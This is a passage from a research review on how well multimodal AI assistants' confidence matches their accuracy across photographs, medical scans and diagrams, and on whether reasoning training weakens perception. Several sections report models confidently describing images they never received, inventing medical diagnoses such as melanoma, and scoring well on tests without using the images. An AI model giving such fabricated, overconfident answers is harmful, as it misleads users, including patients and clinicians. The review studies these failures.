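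The model's confidence was the same on captions, but the grading was far more lenient, so the much lower ECE there doesn't show that the model was better at estimating its own accuracy. A caption counted as correct if it shared one content word with the reference caption. An answer to a VQAv2 question had to contain the reference answer or be contained in it, so "couch" would be marked wrong if the reference was "sofa". This strict matching probably makes the 44-point gap somewhat too large.

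Erol also tested SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, which was overconfident on the questions (ECE 0.228) and badly underconfident on the captions (ECE 0.431). Most of its captions had a confidence between 37% and 63%, although the lenient grading accepted 92% of them. Longer answers contain more words that the model could have chosen differently, which lowers the average. Both tests used the same kind of everyday photographs, so changing the task and grading can greatly raise or lower ECE even when the type of image stays the same.

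### Different questions about the same photograph

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when and where a photograph was taken. It used 1,455 ground-level photographs from 80 countries, chosen to contain few landmarks and little readable text. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then ECE. For "daylight phase", models chose between sunrise, morning, midday, afternoon, sunset and night.

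| Model | Continent | Country | Season | Daylight phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5% / 0.021 | 77.3% / 0.054 | 50.9% / 0.041 | 41.9% / 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% / 0.042 | 49.1% / 0.085 | 47.1% / 0.063 | 31.6% / 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.9% / 0.076 | 58.3% / 0.125 | 44.5% / 0.089 | 36.8% / 0.072 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.1% / 0.098 | 53.5% / 0.142 | 45.2% / 0.110 | 33.9% / 0.095 |

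For every model, ECE was higher for the country than for the continent, so calibration depends on the question as well as the image. But ECE was lower for the season than for the country, and lower still for the daylight phase. These figures, from Wasi and colleagues, contradict their own conclusion that calibration keeps getting worse as the questions get finer, down to the daylight phase.

These figures are surprisingly good. They imply that Gemini's mean confidence was between 88% and 93% for the continent and between 38% and 46% for the daylight phase, so its confidence fell by at least 42 points while its accuracy fell by 49. If that is right, a model can be wrong more than half the time on ordinary photographs and still be well calibrated.

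But the kind of confidence these scores represent is unclear. The published prompt doesn't include a request for a confidence score, and it requires the model to answer every field "regardless of certainty", so the scores can't be confidence the models stated in reply to that prompt. Wasi and colleagues also describe all the models as systematically overconfident, which ECE alone can't show.

They also measured the error rate after discarding the least confident answers. It was higher for the finer questions, and they take this to mean that confidence was less informative there. Some of the difference would appear even if confidence were equally informative, because a model that gets 58% of its answers wrong starts from a much higher error rate than one that gets 9% wrong. An AUROC for each question would separate the two effects.

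An ordinary photograph can also come with a question the model has no way to answer. Chen and colleagues collected news pictures from July 2024 and had GPT-3.5 write multiple-choice questions from the articles, such as who had recently held a farewell reception at an embassy. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku both predate the news, so the difficulty came from missing knowledge rather than from how the pictures looked. On a sample of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o said it didn't know 6% of the time and Claude 13%. When the prompt encouraged them to admit ignorance, both did so nearly 70% of the time. The test measured refusals rather than confidence, and a model could work out some of the answers by elimination.

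### Why scores from different studies don't compare

Comparing ECEs for photographs and other images across different papers gives contradictory answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an ECE of 0.443 on everyday photographs in one study and 0.272 on the brain MRI slices in Sabbaghziarani and colleagues' audit. Its accuracy was about 56% in both, so it would seem to be better calibrated on the brain scans. Qwen2.5-VL-72B would seem to be better calibrated on photographs, with an ECE of at most 0.125 on the *TimeSpot* photographs and 0.580 on the diagrams in MathVision.

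Neither comparison means much, because the figure for brain scans comes from percentages the model stated, while the figure for photographs comes from token probabilities in a compressed copy of the model. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes a widespread disconnect between these two kinds of confidence within the same multimodal model. The choice of measure can make a large difference. On open-ended questions about scans, Byun and colleagues report that LLaVA-NeXT-7B had an adaptive calibration error of 0.256 when they measured confidence by agreement between its answers, and 0.539 when they used its stated confidence.

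Even two confidence measures based on repeated answers can give different calibration errors. In *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding*, Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer each question in a VQAv2 test 20 times and turned the answers into a confidence score in four ways. Depending on the method, ECE ranged from 0.108 to 0.445 for the same model on the same photographs. That range is larger than most of the differences other studies found between kinds of image.

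The format and difficulty of the questions matter too, as GPT-4.1's results on MMMU-Pro with four and ten answer options showed. Comparing photographs with unfamiliar images is therefore informative only if the model and the measure stay the same, and ideally the answer format as well.

### The same models on photographs and diagrams

The closest comparison comes from Chen and colleagues' results for their other collections. They tested the same three fine-tuned models with the same measure on each collection, though they did not set out to compare kinds of image. The table gives accuracy, then mean confidence, for film stills, everyday photographs (RealworldQA), the MathVerse diagrams and MMLU, a set of exam questions without images.

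| Model | Film stills | Everyday photographs | Mathematical diagrams | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.0% / 79.5% | 48.0% / 53.2% | 21.5% / 41.4% | 42.1% / 64.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 80.0% / 87.7% | 54.0% / 67.1% | 25.8% / 47.4% | 43.1% / 73.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78.8% / 81.0% | 54.0% / 57.9% | 31.4% / 45.3% | 50.0% / 59.9% |

All three models were less confident about the diagrams than about the everyday photographs, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy did. The overconfidence gap therefore widened from 5 to 20 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 13 to 22 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 4 to 14 for Qwen-VL-Chat. ECE also rose, from 0.058 to 0.202 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

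The film stills offer a rough check on whether difficulty alone explains this. Accuracy was 25 to 31 points lower on the stills than on the everyday photographs, about the same drop as from the photographs to the diagrams. Confidence fell 79% to 93% as much as accuracy on the stills, depending on the model, but only 45% to 70% as much on the diagrams. This hints that the models were better at detecting difficulty in photographs than in diagrams.

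This is only a hint. The accuracies on the everyday photographs are all whole percentages, which would fit a sample of only about 100 questions and a margin of error of ten points. The models were also close to guessing on the diagrams, and some overconfidence is hard to avoid in that case because even a guessing model tends to favour one option slightly.

Calibration wasn't always better on photographs. On questions that required models to identify a living thing from a picture and know its habits, Qwen-VL-Chat was right 74% of the time with a mean confidence of 89%. This 15-point gap is slightly larger than its gap on the diagrams.

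The text-only questions are the best evidence that models can be overconfident without an unfamiliar image. On these questions, the gap was 22 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 31 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so both were at least as overconfident as on the diagrams. LLaVA-1.5-7B was also 11 points more confident on the exam questions than on the everyday photographs, even though it was less accurate.

### LLaVA on photographs against LLaVA-Med on scans

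Padhi and colleagues tested a way of correcting confidence by checking answers against the image. They report ECE before the correction for both VQAv2 (photographs) and SLAKE (one of the radiology collections that Byun and colleagues used), which appears to allow a direct comparison between photographs and scans.

| How the 20 answers became a confidence score | Photographs | Scans |
|---|---|---|
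| Overlap in wording between answers | 0.169 | 0.031 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.410 | 0.426 |
| Entropy of the answers' probabilities | 0.445 | 0.390 |
| Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.108 | 0.376 |

The study isn't a matched comparison, because it tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs and LLaVA-Med, a version with medical training and a different language model, on scans. The choice of model can greatly affect calibration. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), by Du and colleagues, reports an average ECE of 0.277 for the general model Molmo-7B and 0.443 for a medical version of LLaVA on the same medical questions.

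The four measures disagree on whether calibration was worse on scans than on ordinary photographs. By the last measure, it was more than three times worse. By the first, it was five times better, but this is less impressive than it sounds because LLaVA-Med got most of the questions about scans wrong, and scores that are low for most answers will be close to a low accuracy.

The last measure is too high when the model repeats a mistake, as it did in 25 of the 75 cases from SLAKE that the researchers checked by hand. For one brain MRI, the model repeatedly gave an answer that included the lungs.

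### Declining questions about pathology

Chen and colleagues also compared how often the LLaVA models said they didn't know the answer on MMBench and on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. They asked each question ten times and counted it as known only if the model was right every time. Then they asked again with a prompt that encouraged the model to say when it didn't know. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

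| Model and test | Declined when it didn't know | Declined when it did know |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, MMBench | 27% | 7% |
| LLaVA-7B, PathVQA | 59% | 48% |
| LLaVA-13B, MMBench | 8% | 1% |
| LLaVA-13B, PathVQA | 51% | 30% |

Without that encouragement, neither model declined a single question on either test. With it, both declined questions much more often on pathology than on MMBench. The smaller model chose poorly which pathology questions to decline, since it declined nearly half of the few it could reliably answer. The larger model was better on pathology than on MMBench at declining the questions it couldn't reliably answer and answering the ones it could.

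The greater caution may come more from the question format than from the images. MMBench is multiple-choice, which makes guessing easy, while PathVQA requires models to write their own answers. On MobileVQA, which is also open-ended, the two models declined to answer 64% and 75% of the questions they didn't know, higher rates than on pathology.

### Unfamiliar, or only harder?

An assistant's calibration is likely to be worse on an unfamiliar kind of image than on an ordinary photograph, because its accuracy will be lower and its confidence rarely falls enough to match. It is unclear whether calibration is also worse than on an equally difficult photograph. Chen and colleagues' results on diagrams suggest that it might be, but their text-only exam questions produced gaps of the same size. Photographs can produce large gaps too. Gemini Pro Vision was 38 points overconfident on deliberately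 hard questions about snapshots from Japan.

An experiment could settle this by testing one model on photographs and scans that it gets right equally often, asking for answers in the same format, and comparing its mean confidence on each. If its confidence were the same on both, the only harm from unfamiliarity would be the lower accuracy. If it were higher on the scans, the model would be missing signs of likely error that it detects in photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had matching accuracy of about 56% on everyday photographs and brain MRI, but the two studies measured its confidence differently. The experiment should also compare AUROC, since a model could have the same average confidence on both kinds of image but be much worse at picking out its mistakes on one of them.

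The models in these comparisons are also old or small, so the results may not apply to newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost no overconfidence gap on portraits.

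## Where does the confidence come from, if not from the image?

Much of the confidence seems to come from text, both the wording of the question and what the model has learned about similar questions. Assistants show no sign of doubt when they describe pictures that nobody sent them, and they often give the same answer when researchers blur the relevant part of a picture. Their stated confidence also depends only weakly on what they have just written about the image. Researchers established these points by changing the model's input, but it is less certain why training produces this behaviour.

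### Answers about images that do not exist

A language prior is what a model expects, based on the question and its general knowledge, before it uses the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how assistants respond when they have only this prior to rely on. They sent assistants 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, without attaching any pictures. The questions covered 20 subjects, from brain scans to newspapers. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty.

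The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without hedging in over 60% of cases on average. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most described it without hedging in 90% to 100% of cases. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that did not exist, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in an image of a crowd it had never received.

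The models detected the missing picture more often in the companies' chat apps than through the API. Adding a line stating that there was one attachment removed that advantage.

When asked to diagnose medical images that were never supplied, Gemini 3 Pro invented diseases more often than normal results. The researchers requested a diagnosis from a mole photograph, heart tracing, brain MRI, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so these figures don't show how often the model would invent a diagnosis after an ordinary failed upload.

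GPT-5 judged only the hedging in the text, so none of these results measures confidence.

### How much of a test score survives without the images

Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading models six standard tests with the pictures or videos removed. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the tests and was highest on the medical ones.

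Those percentages overstate what the models got from the wording, because some of the accuracy is luck. The version of VQA-RAD they used has only yes/no questions, so a model that scores 70% with the scans would score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 71% of its original accuracy. The table gives accuracy without and with images for three of the models on three tests. The figures without images are calculated from the published counts of correct answers. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM covers clinical cases, and the MMMU-Pro figures are for its four-option version.

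| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 47.9% / 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 49.6% / 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 44.6% / 81.0% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 25% |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 63% to 71% of its accuracy on these tests. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, it kept 45% to 57%, which is still a lot for a test of vision. Gemini 3 Pro depended on the images more. On MicroVQA, its counts show that it scored 32 points without images and gained another 37 with them, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than the images added. The counts may come from a separate run.

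The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot accept images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those of models that had seen the X-rays.

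This result shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA's questions without being able to read an X-ray. The small model had learned the patterns in ReXVQA's training questions, which the radiologists had not studied. There is no evidence that GPT-5 or Gemini uses the same patterns, so the result is weaker evidence about the leading models than about the test.

### Why accuracy fell when the model was told to guess

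Without images, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told that they were missing. In one condition, the researchers left out the image without saying so. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and instructed it to take its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower in the second condition on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two.

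Asadi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways a model can answer without an image. When it treats its answer as a guess, it reasons cautiously from the facts in the question. When it proceeds as if the image were there, it makes up image details that would fit, drawing on subtler cues such as how such tests are usually written or what their answers tend to be. Consistent with this, when Gemini 3 Pro was given no images, it scored higher if the prompt named the test, which suggests that it had learned something about those tests in training.

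The drop in accuracy is an experimental result, since only the instruction changed, but the explanation for it is an inference. The instruction also asked for a reason and invited the model to rely on its knowledge, and either of these could have changed its answers. The comparison also covers only one model.

Whatever the reason, test designers who look for guessable questions by telling a model to guess will miss some. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered nearly half of its questions without images.

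### What this does to medical accuracy and calibration scores

As with pathology slides, questions that can be guessed without the scan can make a model look better calibrated than it would be on a patient's scan. For example, an assistant that always states 90% confidence might be right on 90% of the guessable questions and 50% of those that need the scan. Its overconfidence gap would be 20 points on a test with equal numbers of each, but 40 points on the questions that need the scan.

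Byun and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the gaps on radiology questions, because VQA-RAD was one of their three collections. AUROC can also mislead, as it did when pooled over IsoBench, if a model is more confident on questions with helpful wording.

Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each test. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing.

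The filter partly causes the below-chance score. On every remaining question, the model's answer without the image was wrong, so a model that ignored the image and repeated those answers would score zero. The filter also discards questions that a model guessed by luck but could have answered from the picture. The filtered score therefore understates the model's skill, but it suggests that on many MicroVQA questions the images did little to change GPT-5.1's answers. The study didn't record confidence on these questions, though it would be very informative.

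### Blurring the part that matters

The experiments with no image show what the language prior can do alone, but not how much it influences the answer when there is an image. An assistant given an unfamiliar image, such as a CT slice, still receives hundreds of visual tokens, and we can't infer from its behavior without an image whether it will use them well or badly.

A test by Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, comes closer to that question. It keeps the image and blurs only the region that the question is about. Software picks out the main noun in the question, finds the object in the picture and blurs it. The test then compares the probabilities of the model's next word before and after:

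VSI = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / p′(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability of word w with the original image, and p′(w) is its probability with the blurred one. The score is zero if the probabilities don't change. Across six open models and three collections of questions about objects, visual details, charts and illusions, between 40% and 97% of cases scored below 0.05.

Zhang calls such outputs nearly unchanged, which overstates how little they change. If a model is choosing between two words and the probability of its answer falls from 90% to 80%, the score is only 0.04. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of cases in one sample scored below 0.05, but only 24.5% scored below 0.01, where the change is small. The software also sometimes blurs the wrong part of the image, especially in charts, and some answers are still obvious from the rest of the picture.

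The models still used the images to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole picture, the share of insensitive cases for Qwen3-VL-8B dropped to 6%. The model depended on the picture as a whole much more than on the object in question, so it may often have inferred the answer from the scene, such as guessing that there was a spoon because the picture showed a kitchen.

To test whether the blur was too slight for the encoder to register, Zhang took 83 cases where Qwen3-VL-8B's output had barely changed and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's vision encoder. The classifier distinguished blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of the cases. This resembles Vo and colleagues' finding on five-legged animals and has a similar weakness, because a classifier can detect blur without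 recognising what the blur has hidden.

Insensitivity to the image sometimes went with confident mistakes, but not consistently. In six published examples, three models all gave wrong answers with token-level confidence above 99%, and blurring the relevant object made practically no difference. On one collection, Qwen3-VL-8B made errors in 10.5% of its least sensitive cases and none of its most sensitive, but on another it made errors in 15% of its least sensitive cases and 25% of its most sensitive.

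Stated confidence did not help distinguish these cases. On questions about whether an object was present, its correlation with sensitivity to the blur was between −0.08 and 0.05 for all six models, so a user who saw "95%" could not tell from that number whether the answer depended on the object.

### Confidence that barely depends on the written reasoning

If stated confidence doesn't reflect how the model used the image, it might still reflect the model's own account of what it saw. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, the confidence ratings often changed little when the researchers varied that account. Their results for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B show which parts of it mattered most. They replaced the description of the image, the reasoning or the answer, kept everything else the same, and measured the probability of each possible rating.

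They compared the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the same kind of sum as in Zhang's score, and a JSD of at most 0.1 again counts as almost no change. The researchers repeated the test on a version of the model trained with VL-Calibration, which rewards well-calibrated confidence. That version rates its confidence in its vision and its reasoning separately, so they averaged the two divergences. The table shows how often confidence barely changed, as a range over four collections.

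| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had another model write the alternative descriptions and told it to stay consistent with the image and keep the same answer. Two accurate descriptions of one triangle should give the same confidence. The results for replaced answers are stronger evidence, though two wrong answers should also get equally low ratings.

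In a sharper test in the same paper, the researchers changed one number, colour or object in a correct description, inserted a mistake into correct reasoning, or replaced the right answer with a wrong one. If the model checked what was written, its confidence should have dropped, but the average drop was only 5.9 points out of 100 for the 4B model and 8.4 for the 8B model. After calibration training, the drops were 5.3 and 6.5 points. Errors in the image description had the least effect.

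Some of the errors were hard to spot. A separate model asked to pick the flawed version chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the flaw was in the description or the reasoning, the final answer was still right, so a model that could solve the problem from the image had some reason to stay confident. But a third of the comparisons involved a plainly wrong answer, so neither point easily explains why confidence fell so little on average.

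The researchers also hid the written text from the model when it produced its confidence rating. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. On average across ten collections, hiding everything but the answer lowered confidence by 4.3 points for the 4B model and 7.9 points for the 8B model. After calibration training, it raised confidence by 1.2 points for the 4B model, which could be chance, and 1.8 points for the 8B model.

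A careful model would become more confident on rereading a sound argument and less confident on rereading a bad one, and these changes could average out to near zero. The paper is therefore wrong to treat an average near zero as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning. The changes would have to be averaged separately for right and wrong answers.

Even the model's own expressions of doubt had little effect on its confidence. About 23% of the 4B model's responses contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and 57% did after calibration training. The researchers measured confidence just before each phrase and at the end of the sentence that followed. Confidence changed by at most two points in 78.5% of cases before the training and 49% after, and it did not generally fall.

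Yet the training did make confidence more useful. For the 4B model, average ECE fell from 0.432 to 0.116 and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The researchers suggest that a model can do this by learning how often it succeeds on each type of problem, without checking its work on the current one, though they didn't test this explanation directly. Learning these success rates would be enough to lower ECE, and it would serve users well until they showed the model a type of image missing from its training.

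### When token-level and stated confidence disagree

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence often give different results, as Ferdous found with degraded photographs of food. If the confidence came from a single internal estimate of being right, the results should be similar. Ferdous suggests that small models learn a stock reply to give when asked how confident they are. Qwen2-VL-2B nearly always answered 90%.

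*Instinct vs. Reflection* made the same comparison for seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model wrote one option letter, followed by a percentage for every option. Token-level confidence was the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters, and stated confidence was the percentage the model wrote for the chosen option. The table gives AUROC for four of the open models on the easier MMBench and the much harder MMMU-Pro.

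| Model | MMBench, token-level | MMBench, stated | MMMU-Pro, token-level | MMMU-Pro, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

On MMBench, token-level confidence was the better guide for all seven models, including GPT-4o (0.91 against 0.70). On MMMU-Pro, it was the worse guide for the four models in the table. One possible reason is that the models had to choose a letter before any reasoning, so on hard questions the letter's probability reflected an initial guess. But the two benchmarks differ in many ways besides difficulty, and the study didn't vary difficulty alone.

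Some of the calibration results need care. If the paper normalises its precision–recall score A in the usual way, as N = (A − a) / (1 − a), then accuracy is

a = (A − N) / (1 − N)

This gives an accuracy of 88% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench. The model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.376, which the paper describes as severe overconfidence. But with only 12% of answers wrong, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.12 to the ECE, so most of it must come from underconfidence. The researchers entered 50% whenever a model failed to give a usable number, which may have added to the underconfidence.

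The same formula gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 21% on AI2D, a set of science diagrams on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 82%. The paper attributes GPT-4o's very high token-level ECE there (0.549) to the task's difficulty, but a scoring fault is more likely.

Even without those results, the disagreement between the two measures is too large and widespread to dismiss. The evidence is still only correlational. It shows that the measures can't both accurately reflect one internal estimate, but not which of them, if either, responds to the image.

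### What nobody has tested directly

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the behaviour comes from training. Developers build these assistants on language models that are very good at predicting text, then reward them for right answers to questions about pictures. If the text is enough to predict an answer, the model can get the reward without learning to use the image. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis. Testing it would mean training otherwise identical models, some on questions that can be answered from the text alone and others on questions that can't.

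The images in these experiments also differ from unfamiliar ones such as medical scans. Zhang blurred ordinary pictures and charts, and the tests of written reasoning used mostly mathematical diagrams. Testing whether the language prior causes overconfidence on scans would require blurring the lesion in a CT slice and measuring how far confidence falls.

The closest thing to such a test is the first step of Shen and colleagues' correction for GPT-4o-mini on skin lesions, which removed the preference for one label that the model showed without an image. If the language prior were the main cause of the poor calibration, this step should have lowered ECE substantially, but ECE fell by only about one point. However, the step removes only a fixed preference, and a prior can also affect how the model interprets the image.

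## Does extended reasoning correct misperceptions or make them more confident?

Extended reasoning, the chain of thought that many assistants write before they answer, helps most when a question needs several steps of deduction and much less when the model has misread the image. Its effect on confidence depends on the model and the measure. In a test of four open models, reasoning usually made token-level confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, while agreement between repeated answers remained a good guide. Stated confidence was far better calibrated in OpenAI's o3 than in GPT-4.1, and o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, also had a clear advantage. Models that reason mainly in text had a smaller and less consistent advantage.

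### A sound deduction from a wrong reading

Suppose an assistant reads a scan correctly 60% of the time and draws the right conclusion from its reading 95% of the time. If a wrong reading never leads to the right answer by luck, its accuracy is

0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

Suppose an assistant reads an unfamiliar image correctly 60% of the time, deduces the right answer from a correct reading 95% of the time, and is always wrong when it misreads the image. Its accuracy is then 57%. If its confidence reflects only the quality of the deduction, that confidence is 95%, which is 38 points too high. Longer reasoning might improve the deduction to 99%, which would raise accuracy to 59% and confidence to 99%, widening the gap slightly to 40 points. Improving the reading to 80% instead would halve the gap to 19 points.

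Extended reasoning could correct a misperception or make the model more confident in it. A chain of thought is text that the model adds to its own input, so once it has written that a kidney contains cysts, it can treat the cysts as fact in every later step. But the visual tokens also stay in the input, and the model might revise its first reading if a later step conflicts with it.

*VL-Calibration* addresses this problem by having the model state one confidence in its reading, v, and another in its reasoning, r. It combines them by the harmonic mean:

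confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

With 0.60 and 0.95, this gives 74%, which is much better than 95% but still 17 points above the correct value, the product vr. Training could compensate by teaching the model to state lower values for v and r, but those values would no longer be the probabilities that each step is right.

### Perception in models trained to reason

The main evidence against reasoning comes from *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight open reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, at sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. On five sets of questions about what an image shows, all eight reasoning models hallucinated more than the originals, meaning that more of their answers conflicted with the picture. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people where there were four.

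Developers trained the reasoning models in two ways. Some used only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is right. Others had the model imitate written examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. On four of the collections, the original Qwen2.5-VL scored highest, models trained only with reinforcement learning came second, and models that had also imitated examples came last.

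The researchers then built RH-Bench, a test with 500 questions that mainly require perception and 500 that mainly require reasoning. The table shows the results for the six reasoning models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, perception | Accuracy, reasoning | Length of perception answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | Reinforcement only | 62.3% | 51.8% | 90 |
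| ThinkLite-VL | Reinforcement only | 63.3% | 50.4% | 110 |
| MM-Eureka | Reinforcement only | 62.0% | 54.0% | 140 |
| MM-R1 | Reinforcement only | 60.3% | 54.0% | 140 |
| R1-OneVision | Examples, then reinforcement | 55.7% | 44.2% | 163 |
| OpenVLThinker | Examples, then reinforcement | 59.2% | 48.9% | 188 |

The two models trained to imitate examples wrote the longest answers and made the most perception errors. But they also did worst on the reasoning questions, so they may simply be weaker models. The models also differ in their training data, and each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

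A better test of length changes it within one model. Liu and colleagues did this for five models by capping the number of reasoning tokens, by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, or by shifting the model's internal vectors. For the last method, they averaged the vectors for long and for short answers, took the difference d, and added a multiple of it:

S′ = S + αd

A positive α made the reasoning longer and a negative one made it shorter. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, peaking earlier for perception than for mathematics. Empty reasoning also lowered accuracy on both kinds of question. This may be only because a model trained always to reason has never had to answer without reasoning, but less reasoning still isn't always better for perception.

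Liu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from the image. In their examples, the reasoning model gave less weight to visual tokens than the ordinary model, and the weight fell further when they lengthened the reasoning. In one case, a model correctly reported a gray wall after normal reasoning but not after longer reasoning.

Such a decline could partly be dilution, because attention weights add up to 1 and each new token takes a share. If a model spread its attention evenly over 256 visual tokens and 50 words of text, the image would get 84% of it. After another 300 tokens of reasoning, the image would get 42%, even if it were still just as useful. But the weight on the user's instructions rose, and the instructions don't get longer as the model reasons, so dilution can't explain everything. It also hasn't been shown that the lower attention caused the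 errors.

Another test had less discouraging results. In *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) edited 644 images to change the correct answer to a question, for example by replacing one landmark with another. They asked every model to reason step by step about both the original and the edited image. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VLAA-Thinker, a reasoning model built from it.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLAA-Thinker |
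|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy on edited images | 60.2% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy on 91 questions about the edited details | 16.5% | 31.9% |
| Old answer repeated, as a share of new errors | 69% | 84% |

The last row covers questions the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. VLAA-Thinker was better than the original model at identifying the edited details, so training a model to reason doesn't always weaken its perception. But when an edit misled it, it was more likely to repeat the answer that had been right for the original image. Another reasoning model, Kimi-VL-Thinking, lost less than one point of accuracy on the edited images, the smallest drop of any model in the test.

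Neither study measured confidence, so neither shows what reasoning did to the overconfidence gap.

### What reinforcement training rewards

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer, so a right answer based on a misread diagram receives the same reward as one based on a correct reading. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such training depends on the images by training Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems with the correct diagrams, blank images, or diagrams from other problems.

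The table shows mean accuracy on four other collections of visual mathematics questions. All the models received the correct images during this test.

| Images during training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement training | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Correct diagrams | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Diagrams from other problems | 42.45% | 54.23% |

The smaller model made about half of its usual gain without useful images, and the larger one made nearly all of its own. The larger model scored 0.7 points higher after training with the wrong diagrams, but that difference is too small to show that wrong diagrams help.

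A model can sometimes solve a geometry problem without seeing the image, either because the text contains enough information to deduce the answer or because the model guesses a missing value correctly. With blank images, the 7B model initially solved only 9.7% of the geometry problems. Training rewarded those few successes, which made the model more likely to repeat the reasoning that had led to them.

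One of the test collections, MathVerse, shows where the improvement came from. It sorts its questions by how much of the necessary information is in the text and how much is in the diagram. These are the 7B model's results before and after training with the correct diagrams:

| Source of the information | Before | After | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly text | 54.8% | 59.8% | 5.0 |
| Less text | 48.7% | 50.6% | 1.9 |
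| More in the diagram | 45.9% | 46.7% | 0.8 |
| Mostly the diagram | 45.8% | 47.5% | 1.7 |

Training mainly improved the model's deduction and did little for its reading of the image. But it did not make the model rely less on the image. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the test images with blank ones, the model's mean accuracy on the four collections fell by 21.7 points before training and by 22.8 points after. This fits poorly with the idea that training a model to reason makes it ignore the image, at least on mathematical diagrams.

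It is also unclear how many errors start with a misreading of the image. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (Lu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of 200 hallucinations, which attributed about 16% to faulty perception, 20% to reasoning that drifted away from earlier steps, and 10% to both. These groups cover 46% of the cases if they don't overlap, or 26% if the first two figures already include the 10%. Either way, more than half of the hallucinations have no assigned cause, so the count can't establish whether perception or reasoning causes more of them.

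### Reasoning that returns to the image

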